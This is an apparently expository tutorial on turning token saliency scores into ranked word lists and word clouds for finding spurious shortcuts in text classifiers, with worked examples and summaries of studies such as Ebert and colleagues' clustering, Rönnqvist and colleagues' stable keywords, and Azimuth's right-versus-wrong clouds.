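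A single example can't show whether a classifier relies on a spurious word correlation. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) describes a sentence pair that a classifier labels a contradiction, in which "not" has a very high saliency score. The classifier may react to "not" wherever it occurs, or it may have used the word properly in this pair. Finding out requires comparing many texts that contain "not". Thousands of highlighted texts are impractical to read one by one, but a ranked word list makes the comparison manageable.

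### From token scores to a ranked list

The starting point is a group of texts that the classifier put in the same class.

1. Score every token with the chosen method.
2. Combine the scores of a word's pieces, so that each word has one score.
3. Drop the special tokens that the tokeniser adds to every text.
4. Normalise the scores within each text.
5. If a word occurs several times in a text, keep its highest score or add the scores up.
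6. Keep the $k$ highest-scoring words of each text and set the rest to zero.
7. Remove words that occur in too few texts.
8. Average each word's scores over the texts, and record how often the word was in the top $k$ when it occurred.

The right way to combine word pieces depends on the saliency method. As *More Than Words* notes, SHAP and integrated gradients divide up the classifier's score for a class, so adding the pieces' scores gives the word's share of it. The sum of gradient norms has no such meaning, and it favours words that the tokeniser splits. Three pieces with norms of 0.5 each would total 1.5 and outrank an unsplit word with a norm of 1.2. Since tokenisers mostly split rare words, summing would rank names too high. Using the highest piece score avoids this. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) does so even with integrated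 gradients. Ebert and colleagues leave the pieces separate, which can be useful when a piece is itself the shortcut.

BERT adds a marker to the start and end of each text, and both markers often get high saliency scores. In one short comment that Ebert and colleagues discuss, they took two of the top five places. Removing the markers before choosing the top five would give an auditor two more words to examine.

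Dropping punctuation or common words is riskier. For example, the slash in "3/10" is part of a known shortcut. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) filter out stop words (very common words such as "the") because they consider these words uninformative. Many standard stop-word lists also contain "no" and "not", so filtering with those lists would hide the best-known shortcut in natural language inference.

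When a word repeats in a text, Ebert and colleagues keep its score with the largest absolute value. Adding the scores instead could rank "the", which may occur a dozen times in a long review with a small score each time, above a word that occurs once and decides the label. Adding signed scores makes more sense if the auditor wants a word's total contribution to a text. Signed scores can cancel when averaged over texts. A word that scores 0.5 in half of them and −0.5 in the other half averages zero, so it is safer to average the positive and negative scores separately.

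Ebert and colleagues keep the top five tokens of each text, and Rönnqvist and colleagues keep the top 20 words. The number should be at least as large as the longest shortcut the auditor hopes to find. The shortcut "3 out of 10", for example, is four tokens long. Minimum frequencies also vary. Ebert and colleagues require 20 occurrences in the training set, Rönnqvist and colleagues require five documents, and Mor and colleagues require five occurrences.

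### Putting texts on the same scale

Raw scores from different texts are not comparable. If the auditor takes gradients of the probability, every score in a text is multiplied by the factor $p(1-p)$ derived earlier. This factor is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for a text predicted at 0.60 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for one predicted at 0.99, so the first text has about 24 times the weight. Suppose "Spielberg" occurs in both texts and has a gradient norm of 2 with respect to the logit in each. Its scores are then 0.48 and 0.02, and the first text contributes 96% of the word's total.

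This is bad for an audit because a strong shortcut makes the classifier confident, so the texts that the shortcut influenced most would count least.

Dividing each score by the length of the text's whole score vector removes the factor:

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}}$$

If every $s_i$ contains the same positive factor, that factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Logit gradients don't contain this factor, but their overall size can still differ from text to text, so they are worth normalising too.

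Normalising has two drawbacks. First, a text with no strong cue now counts as much as a text with one, and its top words may rank highly only because of the position bias that Kamp and colleagues found. Second, normalising favours words from short texts. If all $n$ tokens of a text have equal scores, each becomes $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for a 20-token excerpt and 0.07 for a 200-token review. Ebert and colleagues avoid most of this length effect by keeping the top five scores before normalising rather than after, so that five equal scores become 0.45 each in a text of any length.

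### Frequency and reliance

A word can reach the top of a list because the classifier depends on it or because it occurs in nearly every text. Mor and colleagues show how much the ranking formula matters. They use Anchor, a gradient-free method that calls a token an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same when that token is kept and other words in the text are replaced at random. For a word $w$ and a class, let $A^+$ be the number of its occurrences that are anchors and $A^-$ the number that are not. One can then rank words by the count $A^+$ or by the share $A^+/(A^+ + A^-)$.

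The table shows the top ten words for toy reviews that a DeBERTa classifier (a successor of BERT) labelled as not spam.

| Ranking | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| By count | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small |
| By share | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health |
| Combined score | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price |

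Ranking words by how many times they are anchors puts function words on the list, since a few false anchors among thousands of occurrences are enough. Using the share of each word's occurrences that are anchors instead favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor scores 100%.

The combined score comes from a model in which some anchors are mistakes. Mor and colleagues assume that each anchor is real with probability $\alpha$, and derive

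$$q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) \frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value they used, this is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. In a set of tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranked 15th for the positive class by count and below 750th by the combined score.

To compare the rankings, Mor and colleagues removed each list's top words from the texts and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Ranking by share did worst. Counts did about as well as the combined score, but they prefer the combined score because its lists look more useful. That reason rests on plausibility, so it should carry little weight in an audit. A second test provides better evidence. They added a short sentence to every review with the opposite label. "It is just a small item",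 which contains a top word for the not-spam class, lowered accuracy by 60%, while the same sentence with "usual" instead of "small" lowered it by 8%. But they wrote these sentences by hand, so the examples may be unusually effective.

The same distinction works for gradient scores if "salient" means being among the top $k$ words of a text. The share of a word's texts in which it is salient is

$$R(w) = \frac{\text{number of texts in which } w \text{ is in the top } k}{\text{number of texts that contain } w}$$

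Consider 1,000 invented film reviews:

| Word | Reviews containing it | Reviews in which it is salient | Salient when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 980 | 49 | 5% |
| Spielberg | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| lavender | 1 | 1 | 100% |

"The" ranks first by count, and "lavender" ranks first by share. Requiring at least five reviews per word removes "lavender" and leaves "Spielberg" first by share. If these were the only three words, the combined score would also rank "Spielberg" first at 0.63, followed by "the" at 0.34 and "lavender" at 0.03.

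The share of a word's occurrences that are salient is meaningful only relative to chance, which depends on text length. If a method picked the top five words at random, each word would be salient 25% of the time in a 20-word text and 2.5% of the time in a 200-word text. A share of 20% is therefore below chance for 20-word excerpts but eight times chance for 200-word reviews.

The average score also depends on the denominator. Suppose "Spielberg" has a normalised score of 0.5 in each of the 24 reviews in which it is salient, and zero elsewhere. Its average is 0.012 over all 1,000 reviews, 0.30 over the 40 reviews that contain it, and 0.50 over the 24. Ebert and colleagues average over all texts, which ranks words in the same order as their totals and so favours common words. *NormLime* (2019), a method for combining LIME explanations, averages a feature's weight only over the explanations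 that use the feature. This leaves out texts in which the word was present but made no difference, so it can exaggerate how much the classifier relies on the word. The average over texts that contain the word is the most informative of the three, if the word is common enough.

One can also compare a word group's share of the total saliency with its share of the corpus. *TAME* (2026) does this for a Llama model's training data, rather than for a classifier's inputs, by scoring the tokens of answers that give medical advice. Medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but only 0.44% of the attribution among the highest-scoring tokens. Words that state advice with unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly", made up 5.3% of the tokens and 12.9% of that attribution. A frequency count alone would have highlighted other words.

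### What a word cloud leaves out

A word cloud prints the top-scoring words, with higher scores in larger type. Readers can take in fifty words at a glance and easily notice a group of digits or surnames among adjectives. However, they can't read exact scores from the type sizes or tell how many texts a word came from. Longer words also take up more space at the same type size, so readers will notice "cinematography" before "7". Laypeople already overrated longer words in highlighted text.

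Word clouds also omit the context of each word. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (2023) shows clouds of the top 50 tokens for SST2 under several saliency methods. With integrated gradients, the cloud for reviews predicted positive contains "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious". The reviews may have said that a film was never tedious, or stronger praise elsewhere may have outweighed these words. "Pokemon" appears in the clouds for negative predictions, and it could be a shortcut or the subject of a few bad reviews. Readers can't tell from the clouds which of these explanations are correct.

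Every word cloud should therefore come with a table that lists, for each word, the number of texts containing it, the share of those texts in which it is salient, its average score when present, and a few sentences containing it. The invented entry for "Spielberg" would show 40 reviews, 60%, and an average score of 0.30, followed by the sentences. An auditor can usually tell from these sentences whether a word such as "tedious" followed a "never".

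### Earlier word clouds from relevance propagation

Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, made word clouds for each class of a text collection before BERT existed. They trained a linear classifier on 10,000 paragraphs from research papers about ten types of cancer. Its input for each word was a tf-idf value, a word count that gives less weight to words found in most documents. They scored a word for a class by summing over the paragraphs of that class:

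$$r_c(t) = \sum_{k:\, y_k = c} \left( w_{ct}\, x_{kt} + \frac{b_c}{T} \right)$$

Here $x_{kt}$ is the tf-idf value of word $t$ in paragraph $k$, $w_{ct}$ is the classifier's weight for that word and class, and $b_c$ is a constant divided equally among the $T$ words of the vocabulary. They present this as the simplest case of layer-wise relevance propagation. Because the gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, the first term also equals the gradient times the input.

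Horn and colleagues advise against ranking words by their weights alone, because a word with a large weight may occur in very few documents. But their sums can overrate words with small weights. For example, "patients" does little to separate one type of cancer from another, yet it remained fairly prominent in the lung cancer cloud because its large tf-idf values made up for its small weight.

They also ranked words by how much more often each word occurs in one class than in the others, which needs no classifier. They recommend this ranking for exploring a collection, and relevance scores for understanding a classifier. Even for exploration, counts can mislead. In newspaper articles, "Tuesday" appears most often on Tuesdays, so it can look distinctive of a period just because that period contains more Tuesdays than another.

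### Keywords that survive retraining

Because saliency scores vary between training runs, Rönnqvist and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times. They used 38,760 English web texts from a corpus that sorts texts into eight types, such as news-like narrative, opinion, how-to guides and lyrics. In each run they did the following:

1. They split the texts at random, with two thirds for training and one third held back.
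2. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, with new random weights in its classification layer.
3. They computed integrated gradients for the texts that were held back and that the classifier got right.
4. They normalised the scores within each text and kept its top 20 words.

They then averaged each word's scores and kept only words that at least 70 of the 100 runs had selected.

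Without that last filter, the lists were close to useless. The top ten words for informational description were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". Three runs selected "colin", and each of the others came from a single run. "Abstract", which 98 runs selected, ranked 45th. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

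The stable keywords look far more sensible. For discussion forums, they include "faq", "question", "answer" and "thread". About 83% of the keywords belonged to only one class, compared with 91% for a linear classifier and 30% for tf-idf. No word passed the filter for spoken texts. The classifiers were bad at recognising that class (their average F1 score was 26% and varied widely between runs), so there was little successful classification to explain.

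This procedure puts rare words at a disadvantage because each run scored only the third of the texts that it had held back. A word that occurs in one text could appear in about 33 of the 100 runs, and a word that occurs in two texts could appear in about 55. Neither could reach 70, even if every classifier relied on it. Sampling therefore causes some of the apparent instability, and a stable list will miss shortcuts that involve rare names.

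Stability doesn't make a word a good reason for a label either. Rönnqvist and colleagues describe their keywords as linguistically meaningful, and most of them are, but some look suspicious:

| Class | Keyword | Average score | Runs that selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | lyrics | 0.41 | 97 |
| Lyrics | lyricsmode | 0.15 | 91 |
| Persuasion | amazon | 0.21 | 96 |
| Opinion | review | 0.55 | 98 |
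| Opinion | thursday | 0.30 | 98 |

The list for lyrics includes "Lyricsmode", the name of a website, and the list for opinion includes "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday". The website's name may well help a classifier recognise lyrics in this corpus, but it isn't part of what makes a text a lyric. Retraining removes words that rank highly by accident, but it keeps the shortcuts that the classifier learns from the data every time, which an audit of the dataset should find.

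The method requires 100 training runs. Its word list shows what this type of classifier tends to learn, which may differ from what a particular deployed classifier uses.

### Grouping texts before listing words

A single word list for a whole class can hide a shortcut that affects only a few texts. Ebert and colleagues therefore group texts that have similar salient words and make a list for each group.

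They used BERT classifiers and scored tokens by the gradient norm. They turned each text into a vector with one entry for every token in BERT's vocabulary. A token's entry is its highest score in the text if that score is among the top five, and zero otherwise. They then scaled each vector to length 1 and applied k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector is close to the average of its group.

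The first test used SST2 with a planted token-in-context shortcut. Among the texts predicted as class 0, 227 contained the planted pair. With three clusters, one cluster held exactly those 227 texts. Clustering by pointwise mutual information, the count-based measure of word association, failed to isolate them. It put 226 of the 227 in one cluster, but they made up only 22% of that cluster.

For a natural shortcut, they took 2,500 IMDB reviews that the classifier had predicted to be negative and sorted them into five clusters:

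| Share of reviews | Top five terms |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

The last cluster stands out because its top terms come from numeric ratings. It holds only 5% of the reviews, so averaging over all 2,500 would shrink its contribution to these digits' scores by a factor of about 20, and the digits might not reach the top of a single list for all the reviews.

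Ebert and colleagues then used text patterns to search for numeric ratings and found them in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. For each way of representing a review, they report the cluster with the highest precision, which is the share of its reviews that contain a rating. Recall is the share of the 245 reviews that the cluster includes.

| Representation of a review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
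| Gradient norm, top five tokens | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, top five tokens | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average of the token embeddings | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BERT's final vector for the text | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Since 9.8% of the reviews contain a rating, a precision of 0.12 is hardly better than a random sample. Word association fails here because "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews. The failure of integrated gradients is more instructive because the clustering procedure was the same and the scores were different. An auditor who had picked that method would have seen no cluster of ratings. BERT's final vector had grouped the planted examples perfectly, but that success didn't carry over to this natural shortcut.

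Half of the reviews with ratings ended up in other clusters. Most of these had at most one digit among their top five tokens. The classifier may have relied little on those ratings, or the gradient norm may have failed to capture their influence. Ebert and colleagues take this result as a sign that real patterns are subtler than planted ones.

They made similar maps for comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using t-SNE, a technique that places similar vectors close together on a flat plot. One dense group of harmless comments followed a template, "redirect talk:" plus a page title. Software generates these comments, which make up almost 1% of the training set and more than 1% of the test set. The classifier apparently treats the template as a strong sign that a comment is harmless. A classifier learns nothing about toxic language from such comments, and they slightly inflate its test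 score. Word association didn't link "redirect" or "talk" to the harmless class.

The 487 test comments containing "gay" included groups of harmless comments with "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" also among the top five tokens. The classifier had evidently learned that "gay" is harmless in discussions of sexual orientation. But it gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. Developers who want to add harmless examples of "gay" to the training data should therefore choose other contexts, which they couldn't have learned from a single entry for "gay" in a word list.

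### Inserting and masking the top words

To test whether the top words on a list influence the classifier, Ebert and colleagues compared three word lists for toxicity. The first holds the ten tokens with the highest average saliency in toxic training comments. The second holds the ten tokens most strongly associated with the toxic class by pointwise mutual information. The third holds 13 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues, such as "gay", "muslim" and "feminist".

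They inserted each term at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments and computed the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity:

$$\text{change}(S) = \frac{1}{m\,|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( p(x_i^s) - p(x_i) \big)$$

Here $S$ is the list, $m$ is the number of comments, and $x_i^s$ is comment $i$ with term $s$ inserted. The reverse test replaces the terms in toxic comments with BERT's mask token. The table gives the average changes, with the standard deviation across terms in brackets.

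| Word list | Rise after insertion | Fall after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Top salient terms | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.08) |
| Word association | 0.31 (0.19) | 0.22 (0.10) |
| Identity terms | 0.06 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.15) |

The salient terms had the largest effect in both directions, and they also occurred more often in the toxic comments than the terms on the other two lists. The two automatic lists share five swear words, so the average difference of 0.10 on insertion comes from the other five terms on each list, which must differ by about 0.20 on average. These include "stupid" and "idiot" on the saliency list, and "nipple" and "lick" on the word association list.

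These numbers show that the list picks out influential words, but not that those words are shortcuts. All ten salient terms are swear words or insults, and inserting "idiot" into a comment may well make it toxic.

The figure of 0.06 for the identity terms is an average over 13 terms, and the standard deviation is larger than the average, so one or two terms could have a considerable effect while the rest have almost none. Ebert and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't seem sensitive to the identity terms, but an auditor who suspects a particular one should look at the figure for that term.

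### Starting from one puzzling error

The same vectors can help explain a single mistake. Ebert and colleagues sampled 200 misclassified comments and found 28 whose predictions they couldn't explain by reading the text. For each, they looked up the five most similar training comments whose label matched the wrong prediction.

One of the 28 was a harmless comment, ending in a stray "ck", that the classifier called toxic. Its nearest neighbours were insults whose writers had broken up swear words with slashes and other marks, leaving "ck" as a separate token. The neighbours of "Dogs pee more than they poo" used "pee" in crude remarks. Joining word pieces into words could have hidden the "ck" that explained the first error.

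With saliency vectors, they found an explanation for 22 of the 28 errors, compared with 20 for word association, 9 for average embeddings and 6 for BERT's final vector. They acknowledge that the choice of puzzling errors and the quality of an explanation are subjective, and that the difference between 22 and 20 may mean nothing. This was the one experiment in which keeping only the top five tokens helped. With all tokens included, the many low scores had too much influence on which comments counted as similar.

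Ebert and colleagues state several limits of their approach. The vectors record which words are salient but not their order or position, so they can't reveal patterns that depend on word order, position, or text length. They also can't show that a classifier ignores one of its two input sentences, as in the hypothesis-only shortcut in natural language inference. All the experiments used BERT and two-class tasks, and the approach depends on a saliency method that is faithful to the model being examined. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid some of these limits by writing each suspected pattern as a short program that returns true or false for a text, so a pattern can involve both sentences of a pair.

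## Comparing word clouds across classes and between right and wrong predictions

A list of salient words shows which words a classifier responds to, but not whether they cause errors. With labelled texts, an auditor can learn more by making one list from the right predictions and another from the wrong ones. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) describes a free tool from the software company ServiceNow that does this with gradient-based scores. The tool draws a green word cloud of the most salient words in the right predictions and a red one for the wrong predictions, and the user can restrict both to one class. A difference between the clouds can suggest that the model relies too much on certain words.

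### Four groups of predictions

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has four possible outcomes:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Review is positive | True positive | False negative |
| Review is negative | False positive | True negative |

The auditor should compare false positives with true positives, and false negatives with true negatives. Both groups in each pair have the same predicted class, so their saliency scores explain the same output. Words that the classifier uses whenever it predicts "positive" should be about equally prominent in the true-positive and false-positive clouds, and the remaining differences may help explain the errors.

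Comparing all errors with all correct predictions can make a harmless word look like a source of errors. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" for 1,000 reviews, 100 of them wrongly, and "negative" for another 1,000, 20 of them wrongly. "Great" is salient in 30% of the reviews predicted positive, whether the prediction is right or wrong, and in none of those predicted negative. It is salient in 30 of the 120 errors (25%) but in only 270 of the 1,880 correct predictions (14%). The word seems associated with errors only because this classifier makes most of its errors when it predicts "positive".

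Comparing false positives with true negatives doesn't work well either. All these reviews are negative, but the scores explain opposite predictions, so one cloud will be full of praise and the other full of criticism.

With more than two classes, the auditor makes one comparison for each predicted class. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues tried their tool on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to sort users' requests into 150 intents. One request mentioned "travel time" and had the label "distance", but the classifier predicted "travel alert" with 41% confidence. "Travel" and "time" had high saliency scores. Most training examples with "travel" had the label "travel alert", and the "distance" examples most similar to the request didn't contain the word. "Travel" is generally good evidence for a travel alert, so it could well be prominent in the clouds for both right and wrong predictions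 of that class, even though it probably contributed to this error.

Some systems also reject a text when the classifier's confidence is low. The auditor should form the groups before applying such a rule, because the rule removes many of the errors used in the comparison. In the same case study, rejecting predictions with a score below 0.5 cut misclassifications from 5.8% of the evaluation texts to 1.6%.

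### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier predicts "positive" for 1,000 film reviews, and 900 of those predictions are correct. The auditor records the five most salient words in each review.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in the top five | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| "Spielberg" not in the top five | 855 | 80 | 9% |
| "10" in the top five | 90 | 2 | 2% |
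| "10" not in the top five | 810 | 98 | 11% |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a salient word goes with errors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of right and wrong predictions with the word in the top five, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers without it. For "Spielberg",

$$\text{OR} = \frac{b/a}{d/c} = \frac{20/45}{80/855} = 4.75$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that errors are equally common with and without the salient word. An approximate 95% interval is

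$$\exp\left(\ln \text{OR} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}}\right)$$

which gives about 2.7 to 8.4. The whole interval is well above 1, so "Spielberg" is a suspect.

The clouds will show this only if the size of each word depends on the share of texts in the group where it is salient, rather than on the raw count. "Spielberg" is salient in 45 right predictions and 20 wrong ones, so raw counts would make it larger in the cloud for right predictions. But it is salient in only 5% of the right predictions, compared with 20% of the wrong ones.

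The errors might occur because people who review Spielberg's films write long, divided reviews that are hard to classify, whatever weight the classifier gives to the name. The auditor can check this with reviews that contain the name outside the top five. Suppose 50 of these reviews are predicted positive. If 5 of the predictions are wrong, the error rate is 10%, close to the average, so errors are associated with a high score for the name rather than its presence alone. If 15 are wrong, the error rate is 30% even where the name had a low score, so the reviews themselves are probably harder to classify.

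### Shortcuts that also hold on the test set

The token "10" has an odds ratio of 0.18, with an interval of about 0.04 to 0.76. Predictions with "10" in the top five are wrong far less often than the others, so the token would be tiny in the error cloud. But it comes from ratings such as "10/10", so it is still a shortcut if the classifier should be judging the prose. An auditor who looked only at the error cloud would find "Spielberg" and miss the rating, which is salient in more reviews.

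Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If $w$ stands for "the word is in the top five", then

$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{wrong})}{P(w \mid \text{right})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid w)\,/\,P(\text{right} \mid w)}{P(\text{wrong})\,/\,P(\text{right})}$$

The left side, which compares the word's prominence in the two clouds, is 4 for "Spielberg" and 0.2 for "10". A word is more prominent in the error cloud only if the predictions associated with it are wrong more often than the average prediction for that class. The same cue can therefore stand out in one classifier's error cloud and not in another's. If 5% of the predictions associated with a cue are wrong, the cue is about half as common among errors as among successes for a classifier with a 10% error rate, but about five times as common for one with a 1% error rate.

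The word cloud for wrong predictions shows cues that fail on the test set. A shortcut that also holds in the test set, like the "redirect talk:" template in Wikipedia comments, will appear in the cloud for right predictions.

An auditor can find such shortcuts in three ways. The first is to compare the clouds for different classes, where digits in both clouds would suggest that the classifier relies on ratings. The second is to test the classifier on new data, such as reviews from a site where people don't write scores into the text. The third is to have someone who knows the task check whether each word in the cloud for right predictions is a reason for the label. Error rates can't replace this judgement, because "superb" may have the same low error rate as "10".

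### Comparing the clouds of different classes

To compare classes, the auditor makes one word cloud for each predicted class and sorts the prominent words into those that belong to the topic, those that don't, and those prominent for several classes.

*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* includes word clouds and highlighted texts for AG News, a collection of news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The classifier put an article about failed labour talks in the National Hockey League in Sports, and the paper's own saliency method gave "Hockey" a high score. The word is a sensible reason to choose Sports, but the article's subject is close to business news, so an auditor might want to check whether any mention of hockey would be enough for that label.

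The classifier correctly labelled another article, about a Dutch shop that sells music downloads, as Sci/Tech. Occlusion, which replaces three neighbouring tokens at a time and measures the change in the output, highlighted "AMSTERDAM" and "Dutch", which have no clear connection to that class. One article is weak evidence, but if Dutch place names were prominent in the whole Sci/Tech cloud, there would be good reason to suspect a spurious correlation.

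Some words are harder to sort. "Iraq" and "Baghdad" had high scores in a World article about a kidnapped charity worker. The collection dates from the mid-2000s, when Iraq was constantly in the news, so the same words may be weaker evidence in articles from other years. A classifier can also rely on one form of a word. In Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues' case study, the clouds suggested that the classifier depended on the plural of a particular noun. The noun may well belong to the topic, but the singular should work too.

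### Words that are prominent for several classes

To build its clouds, *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* adds up a token's scores over all texts with the same predicted class. It then multiplies the total by the token's inverse document frequency in 50,000 Wikipedia articles, a weight that is larger for rarer tokens. The paper measures how far the resulting lists overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}\, k} \sum_{a < b} |T_a \cap T_b|$$

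Here $T_a$ is the set of the top $k$ tokens for class $a$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\binom{C}{2}$ is the number of pairs of classes. An overlap of 0 means no token is on two lists.

The table shows how many of their top 50 tokens each pair of AG News classes shares. One column gives the counts for integrated gradients, and the other gives them for the paper's own method, which computes gradient times activation at a middle layer of RoBERTa and uses the model's word-prediction layer to assign the results to tokens of the text.

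| Pair of classes | Integrated gradients | Examples | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| World and Sports | 25 | Reuters, AP, Thursday | 0 |
| World and Business | 21 | ASHINGTON, Tuesday, surged | 6 |
| Sports and Business | 17 | ONDON, Wednesday, rallied | 2 |
| World and Sci/Tech | 9 | Reuters, AFP, unveil | 1 |
| Sports and Sci/Tech | 8 | Reuters, showdown, pesky | 0 |
| Business and Sci/Tech | 9 | profits, Craigslist, Quote | 1 |

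The overlap is about 30% for integrated gradients and 3% for the paper's own method. Many of the shared tokens are news agencies, weekdays, and pieces of all-caps place names, such as "ASHINGTON" from "WASHINGTON". These probably come from the datelines that open many news items, such as "AMSTERDAM (Reuters)". "ANGEL", presumably from "LOS ANGELES", is on all four lists for integrated gradients.

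Such tokens may appear on several lists because of how the lists were made. Datelines are common in news, so the small scores of their tokens add up to a large total. Agency names and capitalised place names are presumably much rarer in Wikipedia, so the weighting raises their totals further. An auditor could avoid both effects by using a token's average score when it is present, without weights based on another kind of text.

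But a shared token can also influence the classifier's decision. With four classes, a token that counts against Sci/Tech raises the probability of the other three. A shared token may also be part of a longer shortcut. For example, "10" occurs in both "10/10" and "3/10", so an auditor who dismissed every shared token would miss half of each rating.

*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* treats low overlap as a sign of a good saliency method, because important tokens should tell classes apart. This tests plausibility, and the paper's own results show that it can rank methods differently from tests of faithfulness. When tokens were hidden in order of importance on AG News, accuracy fell faster with integrated gradients than with the paper's method (the areas under the accuracy curve were 0.661 and 0.739, where lower is better). Integrated gradients was therefore better at finding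 tokens that the classifier needed, even though it had nine times as many shared tokens. On the film reviews of SST2, the paper's method did better on both tests, although the rival methods there were applied to a larger version of RoBERTa.

The overlap on SST2 was small for every method. Plain gradients had three tokens on both lists: "slick", "pokemon" and a quotation-mark token. SmoothGrad had six, including "creepy", "dreadful" and "pokemon". "Slick" makes sense on both lists because it can be praise or a complaint. "Dreadful", like "tedious", is puzzling in the cloud for positive predictions, and an auditor would have to read the reviews to explain it.

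### Reasons to distrust a difference between clouds

A good classifier makes few mistakes, which leaves little data for the comparison. Suppose the invented example had one fifth as many reviews, with "Spielberg" salient in 9 of 180 right predictions and 4 of 20 wrong ones. The odds ratio would still be 4.75, but its confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 17, and the formula is unreliable with counts this small. The problem is worse with many classes. A class with 20 test texts and 94% accuracy has about one error, which is not enough for a word cloud. The auditor can pool related classes or score more labelled texts.

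If the auditor tests 2,000 words at the usual 5% level and none of them is connected with errors, about 100 will look significant. Rare words are especially likely to mislead. With an average error rate of 10%, the classifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all three reviews wrong when a word is salient in only three. Among 2,000 such words, about two would be salient only in misclassified reviews by chance.

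The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of words, so here the log odds ratio must be at least about 4.2 standard errors from zero. "Spielberg" passes in the full example, at 5.3 standard errors, but fails in the smaller one, at 2.4. Another option is to pick suspect words using half of the texts and test only those words on the other half.

**Wrong labels.** When the classifier is right but the label is wrong, the prediction counts as an error, and the words that supported it go into the error cloud. Even a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts have wrong labels, and a two-class classifier finds the true class 95% of the time. It makes 49 real errors on the 980 correctly labeled texts, and 19 of its correct predictions on the other 20 are counted as errors. Wrong labels then account for 28% of the apparent errors, though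 only 2% of the texts have them.

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues found 18 mislabelled texts in the evaluation set of a dataset they describe as relatively clean. They also noticed that four texts were labelled "change accent" instead of "change account". A systematic error like this could put "account" in the error cloud for its own class. There are usually few enough wrong predictions to read before drawing the cloud.

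The gradient norm has no sign, so the error cloud mixes words that misled the classifier with words that opposed the mistake. In a false positive, for example, "tedious" may have a high score because it pushed the classifier towards the right answer, even though other words outweighed it. Gradient times input has a sign, but it did badly in the planted-shortcut tests on BERT. It is safer to mask the word and see whether the probability of the predicted class falls or rises.

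Misclassified texts differ from the rest in ways unrelated to shortcuts. In the study of 150 intents, accuracy was about 8% worse on short sentences than on long ones and about 10% worse than average on sentences without a verb. Words typical of short requests could therefore be prominent among the errors even if they didn't cause them. In film reviews, "but" and "although" may be prominent because mixed reviews are difficult to classify.

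To reduce this problem, the auditor can match each wrong prediction with right predictions for texts of similar length and difficulty. The classifier's own confidence is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a shortcut raises it. The judgement of human readers or of a different classifier is better.

### What people can tell from the top words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, provide evidence about how misclassified texts differ from correctly classified ones. They trained BERT classifiers on IMDB film reviews and AG News. From each dataset they took 100 texts that the classifier got right, and later 100 that it got wrong.

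Lu and colleagues showed crowd workers only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words of a text, with dots in place of the others, and asked them to guess its class or answer "I don't know". They compared seven saliency methods with a random choice of words. Five workers judged each version of a text, and it counted as recognised if the true label got more votes than any other answer. Each of the two rounds involved 400 workers.

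The table gives the number of texts out of 100 that workers recognised.

| Words shown | IMDB, classifier right | IMDB, classifier wrong | AG News, classifier right | AG News, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at random | 25 | 19 | 46 | 15 |
| 5 by plain gradient | 75 | 33 | 65 | 29 |
| 5 by integrated gradients | 74 | 21 | 79 | 50 |
| 40 at random | 54 | 38 | 73 | 24 |
| 40 by plain gradient | 85 | 50 | 77 | 23 |
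| 40 by integrated gradients | 87 | 30 | 80 | 26 |

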